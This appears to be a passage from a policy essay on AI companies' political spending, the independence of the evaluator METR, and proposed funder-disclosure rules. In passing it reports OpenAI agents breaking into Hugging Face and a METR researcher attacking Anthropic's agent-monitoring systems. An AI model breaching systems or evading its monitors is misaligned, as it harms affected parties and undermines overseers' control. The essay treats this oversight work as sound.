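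The coalition had by then put the ballot measure on hold and was asking groups to endorse a list of priorities for the legislature, which the Standard considered "vague but fairly uncontroversial". The funder's identity still mattered because of the original measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because they thought it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations that they linked to ChatGPT. A child-safety group that knew who was paying would have had good reason to check how the proposal would affect lawsuits.

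### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports rapid AI development and lighter regulation. It had raised $75.5 million by March 31, 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and four people gave $75 million of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Their combined donations were about twice what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

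Very little of this money came openly from companies. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) attributed the $25 million raised in early 2026 to Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, but Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, lists it as two personal gifts of $12.5 million each. OpenAI says it is not responsible for the super PAC. The company may not have funded it, but a gift from a company's president is much harder to separate from the company than an engineer's signature on a letter.

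Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The difference between that sum and the total in election filings is probably pledges and money given to groups that do not publish their donors. Leading the Future passes much of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. It gave them $10 million each in the second quarter and had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By late 2026 the network had made 239 campaign expenditures totaling $37.3 million, according to Citation Needed.

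Disclosure can also come too late to help voters. Building the Future, an arm of the network that promotes data centers, started running ads in mid-October and spent $2.5 million supporting Republican candidate Darline Graham. According to Transformer, its filings through September 30 showed no money raised, so voters could not use them to find out who was paying for the ads.

Build American AI, which employs Nathan Leamer, is the network's nonprofit. It runs ads about legislation, wants federal AI rules instead of state ones, and organizes what it presents as grassroots opposition to stricter regulation. Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, but Build American AI does not have to name its other donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) calls it a "dark money" organization. A legislator who hears from the supporters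 it organizes cannot find out how much of the effort comes from Andreessen, from an AI company or from people with no stake in the industry.

### Gifts from Anthropic and its staff

Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs. Axios found that one of these, Public First PAC, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. His gift is probably part of the $3.4 million.

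| Recipient | Donor | Whose money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz | Personal | $50 million |
| Leading the Future | Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | $25 million |
| Leading the Future | Perplexity | Company | $100,000 |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | Company | $20 million |
| Public First PAC | Amodei, other Anthropic staff and others | Mostly or partly personal | $3.4 million in one quarter |
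| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI | Company | $10 million pledged |

A law restricting political gifts by AI companies would have stopped Anthropic's $20 million gift but not the Brockmans' $25 million. The safety side would have lost its largest known gift, while most of the money on the industry's side would have been unaffected. Some companies do fund political committees under their own names. Google and Meta, for example, launched a super PAC focused on California, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*.

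Staff donations are also hard to interpret. An Anthropic researcher who gives to Public First PAC may fear AI, want rules that favor her employer, or both. Her donation is public and comes from her own money, so it resembles signing an open letter, except that a wealthy colleague can give a thousand times as much.

### The dispute over METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" to check its safety practices. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to staff and investors connected with Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

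METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano directed, and became a separate organization in 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, so METR has ties to Anthropic's main rival as well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

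The newsletter writer Kevin Bass (2026) made the broader accusation that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because its funding depends on Anthropic shares that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, gave to his foundation. Bass valued the shares at more than $7.7 billion. That figure appears to be a maximum, because Forbes estimated that the foundation held up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos did not verify the accusation.

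METR relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, so "payroll" is the wrong word for its finances. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it also earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office. The list of supporters is incomplete. It names neither Moskovitz's foundation nor Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that advises the foundation, but it does include pooled funds, whose original donors are harder to trace, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn.

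METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's policy is to reduce other conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. These rules answer the accusation about payment, but they do not remove the influence of friendships or large donors.

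### Why access gives more control than a shared donor

A company can influence an evaluator most directly by giving it instructions, or less directly by paying it, since both know the payments could stop after a bad report. Influence through a shared donor takes several more steps. The donor has to want to protect the company's value, learn what the evaluator is likely to publish, and either threaten its funding or be expected to. A donor who fears AI might also give to METR and invest in Anthropic out of that fear, without using either to control the other. Infobae found no evidence that METR follows Anthropic's instructions.

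The financial motive could still be large. If the foundation's stake is worth $7.7 billion, a report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the foundation $77 million, more than the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. But the critics lack evidence that anyone used this leverage. The case against OpenAI's coalition is much stronger, because OpenAI's lawyers created the group and OpenAI paid for it.

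METR depends on Anthropic more directly for access. AI companies give it many free tokens (the units in which they measure model use), and it cannot study unreleased models or internal data without their permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR seems to meet the financial requirement better than the operational one.

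Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under an agreement announced in October, six METR employees work with company hardware and office space and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights and need approval to publish. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

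METR's work in November shows how redactions can limit even a cooperative review. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei had just called for a slower pace. Redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions but accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could help others speed up too.

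The finding is weak evidence of independence because, although it embarrassed Anthropic politically, investors considering the company's planned stock market listing may have welcomed it. METR's *Updates* offer a better example, reporting that in March a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as in more established industries. Fees would make an evaluator less dependent on a few philanthropists but give the company being evaluated the direct leverage that METR has tried to avoid by refusing payment. Having the company pay into a common fund, and someone else choose the evaluator, would avoid both problems.

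### Naming the funder in every approach

Federal law already contains a weak version of this remedy. If a covered official asks during a conversation, a lobbyist must say whether she is registered and name her client. Congress could make the statement automatic and extend it to the client's main funders. An email from the California coalition would then have begun by saying that OpenAI funded the coalition. That one-sentence disclosure would have let the child-safety groups demand changes or refuse to join before their names appeared anywhere.

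The rule would need to cover the donors behind a group's direct donor. Otherwise Build American AI could name only Leading the Future. A legislature could require a group to name any company or person that provided, say, at least a tenth of a campaign's money, directly or through other groups. The rule would also have to cover donations for general purposes, because a company could otherwise avoid being named by not mentioning the campaign when it donated.

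Donors have a legitimate interest in privacy. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, because the state collected far more names than it needed and the requirement might have deterred people from giving. A disclosure rule limited to large funders of a particular lobbying campaign would be narrower. Limiting it to companies that the bill would regulate would make it narrower still, but it would then not cover individual donors such as the Brockmans.

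Approaches to partner groups are harder to regulate than approaches to officials because they take place between private organizations. Nonprofits can protect themselves by refusing to endorse anything until the organizer states in writing who is paying. This would work even where a court would strike down a law requiring that disclosure, but a small charity that badly needs allies may not want to ask.

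### Declarations by witnesses and evaluators

METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on September 30, 2026, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Sacks had questioned METR's independence earlier that month. A short declaration of METR's main funders, its free tokens and its staff's ties to AI companies would have let senators judge the criticism. Senators should not have to look for this information, even though much of it is already on METR's website.

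House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose certain federal grants and payments from foreign governments. A committee could also require them to disclose funding from AI companies and their large investors, along with any equity they hold. The same requirement would apply to a witness from Build American AI, so the group would have to name donors it now keeps secret or decline the invitation. That is a reasonable choice to impose on a group whose main purpose is to influence legislation.

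Evaluators should make a fuller declaration than witnesses, because companies and officials may rely on their conclusions without seeing the evidence. The declaration should cover the organization's funders and any shares held by people working on the assessment. Some research groups already publish part of this. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, acknowledges that it has received funding from large AI companies such as Google. Staff who still own shares in the company under review should sell them or leave the assessment to colleagues, because disclosure is not enough in that case.

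Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a declaration would not change that or who controls the redactions. An evaluator with no conflicts could still publish a misleadingly mild report if the company withheld the worst evidence. Each assessment should therefore also state what access the evaluator requested and did not get. A government official with security clearance could check whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion.
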